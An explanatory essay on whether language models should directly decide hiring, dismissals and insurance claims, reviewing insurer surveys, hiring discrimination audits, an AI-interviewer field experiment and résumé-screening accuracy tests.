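# Should language models decide who is hired, who is fired and which insurance claims are paid?

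## What does it mean to let a language model decide, and where does it happen now?

Employers have long used software to help decide whom to hire and whom to dismiss, and insurers have used it to help decide which claims to pay. Newer products increasingly use a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to documents and instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Such a model can process a thousand résumés or a long claim file very quickly, and its output can be a verdict.

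Usually a person still acts on that answer. A recruiter sees a score next to a name, or an adjuster (the insurer's employee who handles claims) sees a suggested payment, and then decides. The dispute is about removing that person. Under direct control, the model's output takes effect as the decision, with no further decision by a person. The deployer is the employer or insurer that uses the model and writes its instructions. The affected person is the applicant, worker or claimant, and an adverse decision is one that harms them: a rejection, dismissal, denial or reduction.

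To say that a model "decides" in this sense implies nothing about whether it thinks. It describes what happens after the output appears.

### Three decisions and two kinds of error

Hiring is mostly prediction. The employer uses a résumé, and perhaps a test and an interview, to predict how well someone will do a job they have not started. It later sees how the people it hired perform, but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

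Firing is a different kind of decision. Someone has to establish what the worker did and judge whether it was bad enough or, if the issue is need, judge whether the firm can do without the job. A language model works from the documents that someone gives it, but much of the evidence on conduct is never written down, such as what a supervisor said in the corridor or why the worker was late three times in March.

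Claim adjudication, which means deciding whether a policy covers a loss and how much the insurer owes, is closer to legal work than hiring or firing is. Of the three decisions, it comes nearest to having a right answer, because the contract exists, the loss has already happened, and a second reader with the same file can check the result. The answer is a little less clear in health insurance. In prior authorisation, a health insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, and the decision often depends on whether the treatment is medically necessary, which doctors disagree about.

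All three decisions can be wrong in two ways. One is wrongful refusal, which means rejecting a qualified applicant, dismissing a worker without good cause or denying a valid claim. Screening software might reject a nurse who wrote "RN" because the instructions asked for a "registered nurse". A warehouse might dismiss a picker for missing targets in a week when the scanners kept failing. An insurer might deny a claim for a burst pipe by treating it as flood damage, which the policy excludes.

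A wrongful acceptance means advancing an unqualified applicant, keeping a worker who should go, or paying an invalid claim. For example, the nurse advances because nobody notices a lapsed licence, the picker stays despite faking safety checks, or the insurer pays for a dent that was there before the policy began.

A deployer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If the software rejects every applicant who scores below 70, raising the cutoff to 80 rejects more unqualified people and also more qualified ones. How many of each depends on the mix of applicants. If 950 of 1,000 insurance claims are valid, and a model errs on 2% of valid claims and 2% of invalid ones, it wrongly refuses 19 claims and wrongly pays one. The error rates are equal, but most claims are valid, so nearly all of the mistakes affect people with valid claims.

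### From a document to a decision

A language model only produces text, and whether that text leads to a rejection depends on the software around it.

In résumé screening, the applicant uploads a file, and the software converts it to plain text, sometimes scrambling columns and tables. The software then combines that text with instructions from the deployer or the vendor, which include the job description, the requirements, perhaps a list of things to ignore, and the format of the answer. The format might be a score from 0 to 100, a yes or no on each requirement and two sentences of reasons, each in its own labelled field. A conventional program extracts the score from the model's answer, stores it in the employer's applicant database and sorts the list. That program might also compare the score with a cutoff and send an email. If it does, and nobody checks the email before it goes out, the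 model has direct control. The deployer can move from advice to decision with a small change in the settings and no change to the model.

Claims work in a similar way but with more documents. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, built a system for warranty claims, and it is a good example because they kept the model's job so narrow. The input is the customer's complaint ("The car's air conditioning is not working") and the cause of the fault. The output is a suggested correction, meaning the repair or other action that should follow. An adjuster takes it from there. In symbols, with *x* for the complaint and cause and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the successive pieces of the answer, the model computes

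P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*) × …

The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the claim and what it has already written. Training adjusts the model until the corrections in the company's past claims become likely outputs, so it learns what the company used to do. Mo and colleagues found that in about 80% of the cases they evaluated, the model's output nearly matched the recorded correction. This measures agreement with the old records, so if earlier staff habitually made a mistake, a model that copies it scores well on this measure.

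Mo and colleagues also used the model only to interpret language, with separate tools for the financial modelling. A full claims system would also have to find the right clause in the policy, check exclusions and limits, subtract the deductible and pay the claim. A deployer could give a language model any or all of these steps, or leave the arithmetic to ordinary code, which is better at it.

The newest arrangement is the agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can take actions such as posting an advertisement, placing a phone call or sending an offer. An agent doesn't pause for a person to look at a list unless the deployer builds that pause in.

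### How this differs from older scoring software

Much of the best-known evidence on automated hiring and insurance concerns systems that came before language models. Insurance regulators have started to distinguish between the two kinds of system. In papers for a meeting in August 2026, the NAIC (the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators work together) gives a working definition of "predictive AI". Predictive AI uses data to "score, rank, classify, or flag something", often in pricing or in sorting claims, and usually supports a decision inside a well-defined process. Generative AI, which includes language models, creates new material.

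Older software could use text only after reducing it to numbers. Mo and colleagues describe a series of such attempts going back to 2010. Analysts extracted keywords from claim descriptions, or measured how close a description was to some risk-related word, and fed the result to a statistical formula. This lost most of the context. Suppose a homeowner writes that a pipe burst during a three-month trip abroad and that a neighbour looked in every week. A keyword system registers "pipe" and "burst", but a language model can also take into account the neighbour's visits, which may decide whether the claim is paid if the policy excludes empty houses.

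An older scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs and behaves the same way until someone retrains it. A deployer can change a language model's behaviour by editing a sentence in its instructions. If the deployer changes "some management experience" to "at least five years of management experience", the model immediately starts refusing a different set of people. The drawback is that any test the deployer ran before the edit is then out of date. A language model also gives reasons for its answer in fluent prose, which an older scoring model does not.

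A recruiter who sees a "74" beside a name on a screen may not be able to tell whether it came from a formula fitted to past hires or from a language model told to produce a number. A finding about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Four degrees of control

| | Applicant's résumé | Worker's record | Claim file |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary** | The model condenses the applicant's experience | The model lists complaints and warnings by date | The model sets out the loss and the relevant clauses |
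| **Recommendation** | It scores or ranks the applicant | It flags the worker for dismissal | It suggests paying, reducing or denying |
| **Sign-off** | A drafted rejection waits for a click | A drafted dismissal waits for a click | A drafted denial waits for a click |
| **Direct control** | The rejection goes out | The worker loses the job | The payment or denial goes out |

The NAIC uses a coarser scale in its surveys. "Support" means that the model provides information without suggesting an answer. "Augmentation" means that it suggests an answer and a human decides. "Automation" means that the model's decision is carried out without human intervention. Augmentation therefore covers both an adjuster who works through the file before deciding and one who routinely clicks "approve."

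Ranking often leads to people being rejected without human review, even though it looks like one of the milder arrangements. Say 1,000 people apply for a job and a model ranks all of them. The recruiter reads the top 40 files, interviews six people and hires one. The recruiter can truthfully claim that a human made the hire, but the other 960 applicants were refused without anyone opening their files. The model's ranking was a recommendation for the top 40, but for everyone else it was the decision, together with the point at which the recruiter stopped reading.

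In practice, a person is part of the decision only if somebody looked at the applicant's file before the refusal took effect. For most applicants on a long ranked list, nobody did, even if the vendor promises human oversight. Recruiters didn't read all 1,000 résumés before ranking software either. They skimmed, or took the first 200 to arrive and ignored the rest, so ranking often replaces an arbitrary process rather than a careful one.

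A model can also have direct control over acceptances only. One health insurer told the NAIC that its model was meant to approve prior authorisation requests automatically or pass them to a human for normal review, and "NOT to deny authorizations". If the model wrongly approves a request, the insurer loses money, but if it wrongly holds one back, a person reviews it and the patient loses time. When an employer reads only the top half of a model's résumé ranking, nobody checks the applicants in the lower half. Both systems are "AI with a human in the loop", but an applicant wrongly ranked in the lower half is in a much worse position than a patient whose request is wrongly held back.

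### What the insurance surveys counted

People discussing AI in insurance often cite figures of 84% for health insurers, 88% for auto insurers and 70% for home insurers. These figures come from surveys that state regulators ran with the NAIC, but they don't all measure the same thing.

The 84% figure refers to current use. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the NAIC, covers 93 companies that answered a survey by sixteen states, sent out in October 2024. Of these, 78 said they were using AI or machine learning. In its May 2025 news release, the NAIC said only that insurers were using the technology "in some capacity" (NAIC, 2025).

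The other two figures include companies that don't yet use AI. In the home survey, which Gaffney (2023) summarised for the regulators in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, 136 of 194 companies used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore using it. The 88% for auto insurers, from Gaffney (2022), in *2021 Private Passenger Auto Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, also includes companies that were only planning or exploring. People who repeat these figures tend to leave out that detail. Hilton (2023), in *NAIC survey*, included it in the opening sentence, but the headline was that 88% of insurers "are using" AI.

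Counted that way, the health figure rises to 92%, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), and the figure for life insurers is 58%. Even then the comparison is unreliable, because the health and life surveys included generalised linear models, a statistical technique insurers have used for decades, while the auto and home surveys left them out.

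None of these percentages is about language models in particular. The auto survey is dated 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In the home survey, about a third of the model types in claims work were ensembles and similar techniques, which typically combine many small statistical models, and another third were neural networks, which are good for tasks like judging photographs of damage. The health survey is recent enough to include language models, but its definition of AI covers much else besides them.

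Among 76 companies that sell individual health cover, 52 said that they use, plan to use or are exploring AI to review prior authorisation requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. Only nine said the same for denial, with four in production. The report's summary gives the share of companies that "use" AI for denials as 12%, but this includes five that were still at the research stage. These counts are rough, because elsewhere in the same survey only 18 companies reported having any AI in production for prior authorisation, which is hard to reconcile with 29. Still, the gap between approving and denying is wide enough that some reporting errors would not erase it, and it fits the approve-or-refer design described above.

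The survey also asked companies to estimate what share of their algorithms, excluding linear models, ran with no human intervention. Of the 84 that answered, 54 said zero, another 27 said 5% or less, one said 20% and two said 75%. Direct control is probably rare in health insurance, but these answers are weak evidence of that because the question counts algorithms. A program that settles a million small claims counts the same as one that hardly anybody uses. One irritated respondent asked, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The question also covers marketing and data processing as well as claims.

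### Where direct control exists

In insurance, the best evidence is for automatic approval. Humphreys lists 29 companies in the individual health market under "auto-decision on non-fraudulent claims", which appears to mean that software approves a claim if it finds no sign of fraud. The survey's questions generally count plans and exploration along with use, so at most 29 were actually doing this. Several health insurers also wrote, in identical wording, that "AI driven claims automation" was already in use, so they may well belong to the same group. Gaffney counted 50 auto insurers that used AI to determine settlement amounts, but only two home insurers. A couple more home insurers were only researching how AI might approve or deny claims. Gaffney's count does not distinguish insurers that paid the amount without human review from those that had a person check it first.

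None of this shows that a language model, as opposed to older software, pays claims on its own anywhere, and there is no confirmed case of one denying claims without a person deciding afterwards. Public programmes are moving towards more automated review. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began a pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*, but AI assistance is not the same as direct control.

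No survey of hiring is as thorough as the insurance surveys. HireVue, which sells hiring software, reports that seven in ten companies use AI in recruitment and human resources, but that figure covers any use at all. Workday, whose screening tools are the subject of a discrimination suit, says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its tools make no hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. That may not be true for applicants in the part of a list that nobody reads.

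The clearest case of a language model hiring people is a single shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how autonomous AI systems behave in real settings, rented the shop for three years and turned it over to an agent named Luna, with $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported. The agent posted job listings and held phone interviews, according to a company blog post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. It then hired staff and has made mistakes with their schedules, as KTVU reported in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

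Fortune (2026) puts the number at two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs itself formally employs, with guaranteed pay and legal protections. Fortune also describes a café where the lead agent handled every step of hiring for a barista's job. It posted the listings, screened the résumés, interviewed by phone and made the offers. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs speaks of zero human "decision-makers".

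That is direct control over hiring if the company's account is right, but what we know of the agents' actions comes largely from the company. The demonstration covered only a handful of jobs and was run by people who wanted to see what would happen. It shows that a language model can carry a hire from advertisement to offer, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the right people got the jobs, and nobody seems to have checked the rejected applicants. If an agent wrongly screened out a good applicant, that would be harder to spot than the agents' other mistakes, because it would leave nothing for others to see. At the café described in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and the baristas began displaying its odder purchases where customers could see them.

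For firing, there is no confirmed case of a language model dismissing a worker with no person deciding after it.

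## What is the case for letting the model decide?

Language models so rarely make these decisions directly that hardly anyone has measured how well it works. The case for letting them decide rests mostly on indirect evidence, some about the failings of recruiters and managers and some about models that do part of a recruiter's job. The best studies are all about hiring, and their lessons apply fairly easily to insurance but much less easily to firing.

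### Identical applicants, different answers

Researchers usually use a paired-résumé audit to test whether employers treat groups differently. They send pairs of invented applications to real vacancies, randomly varying a name or some other sign of group membership, and record the share of applicants from each group that employers contact. The difference between the two shares, in percentage points, is the callback gap.

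Comparing the real people whom a firm turns down would not settle the matter, because the groups might differ in experience or in many other ways. In an audit, the researchers control all of that. Say they send 1,000 pairs. The employer calls both applicants in 200 pairs and neither in 740. In 40 pairs it calls only the applicant with a white-sounding name, and in 20 only the one with a Black-sounding name. The callback rates are 24% and 22%, and the whole gap comes from the 60 pairs that the employer split:

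(40 − 20) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points

Since most pairs add nothing to the gap, an audit has to be large to detect a small one.

The best-known early audit is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg more employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), for which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 points on a base of 6.5%, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

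Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They sent about 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job was due to receive four pairs. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. After adjusting for other differences between the applications, Kline and colleagues put the gap at 2.1 points. (Gao and colleagues cite it as 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap within employers.)

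Callback gaps varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An applicant's chances therefore depended on which companies were hiring.

It is reasonable to attribute these results to people's decisions, although large employers also use software and an audit covers the whole process up to the first call. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with the outside vendor that ran each company's hiring website, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between firms.

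Language models also have callback gaps, and Gao and colleagues found that the direction differs from one model to another. Employers may also have a simpler remedy in centralising their hiring, which requires no new software. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at firms whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, a sign that a central office handled the applications. This is only a correlation, since those firms may differ in other ways, but it suggests that some of the problem lies in leaving each branch to hire as it likes. An advocate of direct control would answer that using one model with one set of instructions centralises hiring as far as possible.

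### When managers overrule a test

Even an employer that distrusts its managers might want one of them to make the final decision, in the hope that the manager will catch the software's mistakes. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a similar situation at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test was an older, standardised kind that didn't use a language model. It produced a recommendation about each applicant, which the manager was free to ignore.

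There is a good argument for letting managers overrule the test. A manager who meets an applicant may notice things the test misses, such as a sensible explanation for leaving the last job. If managers mostly overrule the test for reasons like that, those who do so more often should hire better workers, or at least no worse ones.

Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. Introducing the test had lengthened new hires' stays by about 15%, so the managers who overruled it most gave up part of that benefit. After examining output per hour in the firms that recorded it, the researchers concluded that managers knowingly accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers was unlikely to explain the result. They thought many of the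 exceptions came from bias or error.

This finding is probably the hardest to reconcile with the belief that adding a person always makes a decision safer. If a manager's changes make the results worse on average, the employer would do better to prevent those changes, which is close to giving the model direct control.

But many exceptions can be good even when exceptions do harm on average. A manager who overrules the test 20 times and is right eight times does harm overall, but those eight people still deserved their jobs. The firm might keep more of the good exceptions by allowing fewer overall and asking for a written reason each time. Also, no one assigned managers at random to be strict or lenient about the test, so the lenient ones may have been worse managers in other ways.

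The larger difficulty is that the test was worth following because it predicted how long people stayed, which the firms cared about. A language model that reads a job description and gives a résumé 74 out of 100 has no record of predicting such outcomes until somebody compares its scores with what happened to the people hired. If its scores predict little, managers may be right to ignore them.

The finding is even weaker as an argument for letting a model decide who is fired. A hiring manager has perhaps spent half an hour with an applicant, while a supervisor may have worked with an employee for years. The supervisor may be biased too, but knows a lot that isn't in the personnel file.

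### The experiment with an AI interviewer

The strongest field evidence involving a language model comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, 67,056 of them eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The rest could choose between the two.

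The voice agent combined a language model with software that turned speech into text and text into speech. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, covering up to 14 topics, from the applicant's commute to their career goals, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer. The agent told applicants this at the start of the call.

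| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers (a 12% increase), ten more people starting work (18%) and eight more still there a month later (17%). Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group and 57% of the human group were still employed after a month. This suggests that recruiters had not simply lowered their standards for the AI group, since one would then expect a larger share of the extra hires to drop out. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of the paper, also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

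The firm's own recruiters had not expected this. In a survey after the experiment, 61% expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality, and 48% expected worse retention.

A likely explanation, based on the transcripts, is that the AI covered more topics, with a median of nine per interview compared with five for human recruiters. Recruiters ended interviews early much more often, and the AI was more likely to work through the guide. But the AI failed in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine. Still, 78% of applicants given a choice picked the AI, though they scored somewhat lower on the tests than those who picked a recruiter.

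In the experiment, the AI interviewed applicants, but there was no group in which it decided whom to hire. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a university article about the study, suggests that machine screening could evolve into AI selection. It may, but these results are not evidence that this would go well. If anything, they suggest the recruiters did useful work. When the AI had done the interview, recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the language test than they did after their own interviews, which might be a sensible way to treat evidence they hadn't gathered themselves.

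The study's design also makes the result harder to interpret. In the human group, the recruiter who judged an applicant had also conducted the interview. In the AI group, the recruiter judged an interview that the AI had conducted. Part of the gain might come from separating the two roles, which a firm could do without AI by having one recruiter ask the questions and another decide. The fuller transcripts suggest that this separation doesn't explain all of the gain.

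The setting also favoured automation. Call centres hire constantly, the questions are standard and many people leave within weeks, so staying for a month is a meaningful success there, as it would not be for a head nurse. Jabarian cautions in the Chicago Booth article that the technology currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. After the study ended, he took an unpaid advisory post at the partner firm. That is more a reason to want a replication than to dismiss the result, because he and Henkel had registered their plan in advance and report that the firm had no role in the analysis.

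### Speed, cost and reach

A language model can read every application, including many that a busy recruiter would never open. Even PSG Global Solutions, which tries to interview as many people as possible, used a crude filter for online applicants. An algorithm gave each applicant an "engagement score" based on how much detail they put in the form, and the firm screened out those who scored too low. A good worker who fills in forms badly would do better with almost any system that assessed what they could do.

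This argument is strong when nobody would otherwise read the file, but it gives less reason to believe that the model reads well. A model that reads every résumé poorly can still reject the best applicant, and the employer may trust its ranking more because it covered everyone.

Jabarian and Henkel found no evidence that using an AI interviewer got people into work sooner. They timed the online applicants who started a job. The AI agent was available around the clock, and the median wait from application to first interview contact fell from 0.51 days to 0.32. But the median time from interview to offer decision rose from 2.6 days to 6.7, because recruiters took longer to get round to interviews they had not conducted. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

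An advocate of direct control can fairly point out that the queue was work waiting for humans, so letting the model decide would remove it and save most of a week. Whether that week was wasted depends on how many bad decisions the recruiters prevented, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure. The firm could also have shortened the queue by moving recruiters from interviewing to reviewing, since they now had fewer interviews.

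On cost, Jabarian and Henkel give rough estimates rather than the firm's accounts. They put a human interview at $2.48 in a low-wage market such as the Philippines and an AI interview at between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. They also assume a one-off setup cost of $10,000. The number of interviews needed to recover that cost is the setup cost divided by the saving on each interview. At the lowest AI price, this is

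$10,000 / ($2.48 − $1.30) ≈ 8,475 interviews

At the highest price, the AI costs more than the recruiter, so it never breaks even. In a high-wage market, where a human interview costs an estimated $6.37, the cheapest AI breaks even after 1,972 interviews. Any saving comes from automating the interview. The firm still paid recruiters to make the decisions, and the estimates don't include what it would save by no longer using recruiters for that.

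In insurance, the benefit of speed is clearest when a claim is valid. A family whose boiler has failed in January would much rather have the money in ten minutes than in three weeks, and an adjuster who takes three weeks to approve a routine claim has only delayed the payment. This is a good argument for letting a model approve claims, but a weak one for letting it deny them. An insurer can pay straightforward claims automatically and send the rest to an adjuster, as some health insurers say they do with prior authorisation, and people with clear-cut claims get nearly all of the benefit. A fast refusal also has some value, because a claimant can appeal sooner or an applicant can look elsewhere, but only if the refusal is correct or easy to challenge.

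### Consistency, and testing before use

Recruiters at the same firm can have quite different standards. Jabarian and Henkel compared 61 recruiters who had each been assigned at least 25 applicants interviewed by the AI and at least 25 to interview themselves. Offer rates varied widely between recruiters, and those who made offers to more of the applicants in one group tended to do so in the other (the correlation was 0.87). Differences between regions and vacancies may explain some of this variation. But scheduling software assigned applicants in rotation, so some applicants' outcomes probably depended on which recruiter they got.

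The same worry applies to an insurer with hundreds of adjusters. To check, it could give the same claim file to ten of them separately and compare the amounts they would pay. If the answers differ by thousands of dollars, some claimants are getting the wrong amount, whichever answer is right. Using one model with one set of instructions should make payments depend less on who handles the claim, at least if the model gives the same answer to the same file each time.

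Consistency is only useful when the standard is good. A model could consistently mistake burst pipes for flood damage. Because people judge differently, someone who gets a bad decision in one place may get a better one elsewhere. Kline and colleagues found racial discrimination concentrated in certain companies, so an applicant refused by one of those could still be hired by another. If all the companies used the same faulty model, they would all refuse that applicant.

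The argument about testing is, to my mind of the evidence, stronger than the one about consistency.

An employer can test a model on thousands of invented cases before using it on real ones, which it cannot do with its recruiters. Kline and colleagues had to send applications for 13 months to collect an average of about 770 results per company. Gao and colleagues tested each of 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applicants, using the same instructions every time.

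A deployer can also test the system it plans to use. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They started with applicants who met the requirements, then removed required qualifications, such as a software engineer's database experience, or added desirable ones. The tester doesn't need to know who would have been the best employee, because removing a required skill should never raise a score and adding a useful one should never lower it.

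The researchers found a serious fault in all four models they tested. When asked to choose the better of two résumés, the models picked the stronger one much more often when it came second. A company that discovers this can score each résumé separately or run every comparison in both orders, and the change applies to every vacancy the next morning. Retraining 500 recruiters takes longer, and some of them will ignore the training.

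Mistakes spread as quickly as corrections. A badly worded instruction harms everyone who applies until somebody notices, whereas a prejudiced recruiter harms only the people who apply to that recruiter's vacancies. Testing usually finds only the faults that testers look for, and the deployer has to test again whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model.

Testing helps whether the model advises or decides, but it supports direct control in one respect. If the model decides alone, the deployer can test the entire step from file to decision, whereas if a person decides after the model, a test of the model doesn't show what that person will do with its output. The advantage varies with the decision. The deployer can rebuild or invent a claim file with a known answer, but a dismissal often depends on facts that no file contains, which makes realistic test cases hard to write.

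### From helping to deciding

An employer could accept all of this and still keep a person in charge of refusals. Most of the evidence compares people working alone with people who have some help from a machine. Justifying direct control requires comparing a model that decides alone with the same model when a person can overrule it.

That comparison depends on what the person changes. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of a model's refusals, correctly reverses 15 and wrongly reverses five. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the review prevents ten mistakes on balance. At $10 a file, it costs $10,000, or $1,000 per mistake prevented. That would be cheap if the refusals concerned surgery, but absurd if they concerned $60 windscreen repairs. If the reviewer wrongly reversed 20, the review would cost money and make things worse. Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest that some managers were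 doing roughly this. However, the two kinds of mistake seldom do equal harm. The deployer also pays for the review, while the affected person bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal, so a deployer that considers only its own budget will drop the reviewer too soon.

To find the real numbers, an employer would have to randomly assign some applications to the model alone and others to the model plus a recruiter. It would also have to advance a random sample of the applicants the model rejected, since otherwise it would never learn which of them could have done the job. An insurer has an easier task, because independent adjusters can reread a sample of denied claims. For dismissals, someone would have to investigate each case from scratch and talk to the worker and the supervisor, which is most of the work that letting the model decide was supposed to save.

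## How accurate and how even-handed are models at screening job applicants?

Employers want screening software to pick people who will be good at the job. This is hard to test because employers never see how the rejected applicants would have done. Researchers mostly test instead whether a language model prefers the applicant who is better on paper, and whether it treats equally good applicants differently because of race or sex. The studies below all test language models, not older scoring software.

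### Picking the better of two résumés

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy by comparing its choices with recruiters' ratings or a company's past hires. But a model can do well on such a test by copying the recruiters' mistakes. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by building pairs of résumés in which one applicant is plainly better.

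They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to split each one into required and preferred qualifications, and then to write a résumé that met the requirements and nothing more. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones. If *A* and *B* are the sets of relevant qualifications that two applicants hold, the first applicant should win whenever

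*A* ⊃ *B*

which means that the first has everything the second has and at least one thing more. The rule doesn't cover a choice between someone who knows more Python and someone who has managed people, which is the kind recruiters find hard. A model that fails this test is failing an easy one.

Nine models compared the pairs. The table lists six of them and the share of pairs in which each picked the better applicant. Where a share is given as a range, the two ends are the results for two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

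| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |

The best of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The first column probably matters most, because applicants for a competitive job often differ by one qualification rather than three. The cheaper models did badly in that column, and an employer that buys a finished screening product may not know which model it uses.

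The models could also decline to choose, which counted as an error when one applicant was better. For most models, nearly all errors were of this kind (the median was 93%). The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker applicant in about two-thirds of its errors. Declining to choose does little harm if a recruiter then looks at both files. When the model has direct control, there is no recruiter, so the deployer has to decide in advance whether the software advances both applicants, rejects both or has to pick one anyway. An error rate measured with the option to decline is therefore a poor guide to how a system without that option will perform.

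Accuracy was also lower on messier résumés. It fell by nine percentage points on average when Castleman and colleagues started from anonymised real résumés posted on Reddit. GPT-5 dropped from 94% to 87%, while Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 72% to 43% because Llama declined to choose far more often.

### Scores, cutoffs and order

Roy and colleagues tested six ways of using a model to judge applicants on their 210 résumés. The model could shortlist or reject an applicant, place them in one of five categories, score them from 0 to 100, fill in a checklist of qualifications, choose between two applicants, or rank four. The researchers ran each résumé 20 times and checked whether the average judgment fell when they removed something the job required. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which it did.

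| Model | Yes/no, one requirement removed | Score, one removed | Yes/no, three removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

Scores clearly separated the applicants better than yes-or-no answers did. Part of this advantage comes from the finer scale, since a drop from 72 to 71 counts as a change, while a yes has to become a no on at least some of the runs. An employer that lets the model decide must also convert the score into a yes or no eventually.

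A yes-or-no decision can hide a large difference in scores. MiniMax-M3 gave the original applicant for a software job an average score of 72. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed all evidence of database work, automated testing and web-service programming, each of which the job required. When they asked for a yes or no instead, the model shortlisted both versions of the applicant every time.

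The same score also means different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that a cutoff of 53 best separated MiniMax-M3's own yes answers from its no answers, while the best cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 73. An employer that switched from one model to the other and kept its cutoff at 60 would unintentionally change its standard.

A checklist lets a person see which qualification the model thinks is missing, but some models often miss gaps. After the researchers removed evidence of three requirements, the share of gaps that models spotted ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models' scores also gave requirements odd weights. In the software job, removing evidence of database skills lowered an applicant's score by almost 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and about four with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing evidence of automated testing raised the estimated score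 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro by two points.

When models compared applicants directly, the order of the résumés again affected the results. DeepSeek and Nemotron were more likely to pick the weaker of two résumés than the stronger one if the weaker one came second. In lists of four, the strongest applicant did worse the earlier they appeared.

The test's intended answers are also open to dispute. Roy and colleagues asked 15 people who knew the fields to compare pairs of résumés with the changed passages highlighted, and about 80% of their judgments matched the intended order. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be cases where a sensible recruiter would also disagree with that order.

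Neither test shows whether the applicants a model prefers go on to do better work. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Castleman and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient. None of the discrimination studies below measured this either. Jabarian and Henkel did track people after they were hired, but recruiters had chosen them. If a hospital asks for a management certificate that has nothing to do with running a ward well, a model can get every pair right and still help the hospital hire the wrong manager.

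### What 90% accuracy means for 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 100 of them are qualified, and a model correctly classifies 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

| | Qualified | Unqualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Rejected | 10 | 810 | 820 |

Only half of the people who pass are qualified:

90 / (90 + 90) = 50%

If only one in ten applicants is qualified, a screener that judges both qualified and unqualified applicants with 90% accuracy will produce a list that is only half qualified. There are nine times as many unqualified applicants, so wrongly passing 10% of them adds as many names as correctly passing 90% of the qualified ones.

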